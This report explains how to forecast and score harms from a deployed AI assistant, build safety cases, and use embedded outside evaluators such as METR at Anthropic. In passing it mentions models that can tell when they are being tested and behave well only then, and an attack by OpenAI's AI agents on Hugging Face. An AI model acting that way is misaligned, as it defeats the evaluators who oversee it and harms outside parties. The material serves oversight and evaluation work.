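| Measurement | The same judge as in Stage 2, with the same instructions; experts read every answer it flags |
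| Baseline | The Stage 2 rate stays the same, which would mean 15 a day |
| Publication | The company publishes the result by April 30, whatever it is |

The measurement has to stay the same throughout the forecast period because a better judge can make the assistant look worse. If the developer switches in mid-March from a judge that catches 45% of dangerous answers to one that catches 90%, the count will double even if the assistant gives no more of them than before. The developer can still adopt the better judge, as long as it keeps running the old one until the forecast period ends.

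The baseline is a prediction anyone could make with almost no effort. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed, and readers know this because the researchers registered the comparison in advance.

The developer should also forecast the amount of use and the failure rate separately, so that others can see which forecast was wrong. If the developer predicts 10 million requests and 20 dangerous answers a day, but the public sends 20 million requests and gets 40 dangerous answers, the forecast of dangerous answers was wrong by a factor of two. The error came entirely from underestimating use, because the failure rate was two per million requests, as predicted.

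A promise to publish prevents the company from publishing only its best results. If it makes ten forecasts and each has a 20% chance of being close by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be close. A company that can't reveal a forecast in advance can give a dated copy to an outside evaluator or publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file would produce a different code.

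### Two ways to score a forecast

Calibration applies to single probabilities as well as to the 90% ranges used to test experts. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a forecaster whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of being right on at least nine forecasts in a set of ten.

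Two scores can measure how good an individual forecast was. The multiplicative error compares the best estimate with the outcome by dividing the larger by the smaller, so a perfect estimate has an error of 1. The logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

This score is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it becomes more negative as the probability falls. (The log errors for the Gumbel-tail method were multiplicative errors on a logarithmic scale, which is something different.)

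Suppose two forecasters predict the assistant's average number of dangerous answers a day, and the outcome is 24.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 18 | 12 |
| Probability of fewer than 10 | 1% | 30% |
| Probability of 10 to 19 | 97% | 40% |
| Probability of 20 to 39 | 1% | 25% |
| Probability of 40 or more | 1% | 5% |
| Multiplicative error | 1.33 | 2 |
| Logarithmic score | −4.6 | −1.4 |

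A had the better estimate, but B gave the actual outcome 25 times as much probability. A company that relied on A would not have prepared for 20 or more dangerous answers a day. The multiplicative error is useful for checking a budget or staffing plan, which usually depends on one number. The logarithmic score is better for checking whether the forecast gave enough warning.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has a 25% chance and reports a probability q, the expected score is 0.25 × ln(q) + 0.75 × ln(1 − q). This is highest when q is 25%, so exaggerating or hedging lowers the expected score.

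Very few published forecasts of AI risk have been tested this way. OpenAI's registered forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one product, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' predictions with the results of a single laboratory trial. Most estimates of catastrophes and large correlated failures have no outcomes to compare with yet.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

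A good forecast can look wrong because people act on it. Suppose the developer forecasts 60 dangerous answers a day, adds a filter because of the forecast, and then counts 12. The forecast looks five times too high, even if there would have been exactly 60 without the filter.

Conditional forecasts reduce this problem. The developer could predict 40 to 90 dangerous answers a day without the filter and 8 to 20 with it, then score only the forecast for the plan it follows. The other forecast is harder to check, but the developer may be able to use the filter's records. If the assistant drafted 60 dangerous answers in a day and the filter blocked 48, both forecasts were right. If the developer had retrained the model instead, it would have no blocked drafts to count, but it could run the same requests through the old version.

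A company could also use mitigation as an excuse for any forecast that turned out too high. So whenever it introduces a mitigation, it should record the mitigation and its predicted effect. If the company predicted that a filter would block 80% of dangerous answers but the filter blocked only 10%, the filter can't explain why the company forecast 60 and observed 12.

### From a forecast to a safety case

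People can score a forecast only after the event, but a board or regulator has to decide beforehand whether to rely on it. A safety case sets out the reasons to rely on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope in which it applies, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them otherwise, so a list of completed tests is not enough.

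The assistant's earlier forecast of 1 to 58 harms a day could support a safety case like this:

- **Claim:** For three months after launch, the assistant will cause no more than 100 harms a day on average, with its present model and tools.
- **Argument:** The number of harms depends on the amount of use, the failure rate and the chance that a failure leads to harm. Even with the uncertainty in all three, the forecast is below the limit.
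- **Evidence:** Failure counts from each stage, a survey of what users did with the answers, and estimates from experts where there are no data.
- **Doubts:** The judge may miss failures, the next users may differ from the current ones, and the developer may not have thought of every path to harm.
- **Conditions that withdraw the claim:** The company changes the model or adds a tool, misleading answers exceed 36,500 a day (the top of the range for the failure rate), or the three months end.

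Buhl and colleagues include a similar expiry condition in a sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has some of the same structure. It divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, for example that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, or that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes.

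### Updating the case during operation

Developers in other industries often write a safety case before release and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system that links the claims in a safety case to measurements taken during operation. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system identifies the claims people need to review. For the advice assistant, a rise in misleading answers would trigger a review within days instead of at the next annual audit.

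Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that the methods used to assure everyday systems do not scale up to provide it. Both have long experience of assuring critical systems such as aircraft controls.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to rule out that risk with 95% confidence. Frequent updates would help the developer notice that misleading answers had become more common, but could hardly add to its confidence about an event that rare.

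*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends relying less on the AI and guarding it with simpler components that engineers can understand almost completely. For the assistant, a dose checker could compare every recommended dose with a fixed table. This would support a much stronger claim about overdoses, but not about legal advice, which is harder to check against a table. The checker would also need a child's correct weight, so it would not catch an error caused by confusing pounds with kilograms.

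### What safety engineers criticise

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Habli and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, criticise AI developers for assessing what a model can do without considering where people will use it. For example, a developer might show that the advice assistant can't help anyone make a weapon, but leave out the clinic that closes its telephone line. They want one argument that covers the model, the system around it and the social and ethical effects.

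Buhl and colleagues had partly answered this the year before, writing that a safety case need not cover one specific use, because a general-purpose model will often be deployed widely and used in open-ended ways. The model's supplier can't list every clinic that might depend on it. But the assistant's developer knows much more about its users, so it has less reason to leave them out. Habli and colleagues also call the work on dangerous capabilities essential, so they want developers to add to it rather than replace it.

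Both groups acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics say they can give false assurance. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise. A reviewer who only checks that the document is complete would not prevent that outcome.

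### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can find errors that readers of a published report cannot. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model and counted one missing response as negative. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate. It accepted the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

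METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining how fast the company was improving its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

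This range makes it hard to score earlier predictions. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That looks too low against METR's central estimate, but METR considers 1.3 plausible. His forecast and METR's estimate may also refer to slightly different quantities. A forecaster who had named the index, the models and the method of analysis in advance would have got a clearer result.

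The exact factor matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI-accelerated progress at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this means twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

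METR judged that the August report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Not yet 2" could mean 1.1 or 1.97, and only 1.97 suggests that the company should already be preparing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it, and the company said so itself in its amended filing of November 10.

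Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

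They also know some facts that bear on METR's independence. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

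### Access and the right to publish

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arise earlier in development, such as an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by testing the model alone.

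In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators would see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI.

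| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Models during training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Public reports, including the limits of the work | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about internal-only models |
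| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

The details come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

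METR's new terms at Anthropic are stronger than its earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust that METR had not softened its criticism to avoid a veto.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so it could not publicly say whether it agreed with a forecast before a model's release, when the forecast is most useful. But it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management can act on them. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

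OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

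On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without comparing its forecasts with what happened, so the standards would need to require that comparison.

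### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use these questions to look for the main ways a forecast goes wrong:

| Question | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, and as one opportunity to fail? | A rate that changes sixfold with the definition, as GPT-OSS-20B's did |
| Who will use the system, how much, and in which configuration? | A forecast for the public based on trained staff |
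| If the tests found no failures, how high could the rate still be? | Treating 3,000 clean tests as proof of safety at 10 million requests a day |
| How many failures does the judge miss, and how many harmless answers does it flag? | A low count from a judge that catches one failure in five |
| Could the model tell that it was in a test? | Good behaviour that disappears after release |
| What do all the copies share? | Hundreds of cars waiting for the same remote workers |
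| Which paths to harm might the list omit? | Wrong doses for children whose parents give their weight in pounds |
| Does the forecast beat the assumption that nothing will change? | An expensive method that adds no information |
| How close is the estimate to the threshold? | "Not yet 2" as a description of 1.97 |
| What result would withdraw the claim? | Continued expansion because nobody has been hurt yet |
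| What did the company redact or refuse to let evaluators check? | A conclusion that depends on evidence nobody outside has examined |
| Where are the results of the company's earlier forecasts? | A record that includes only the successes |

A reviewer who has only the published forecast can answer some of these questions, such as whether it defines a failure and names a baseline. Checking the judge requires access to the answers it passed as well as those it flagged. To find out what the copies share, the reviewer would also need to talk to the people who run the system, including people the company did not choose.
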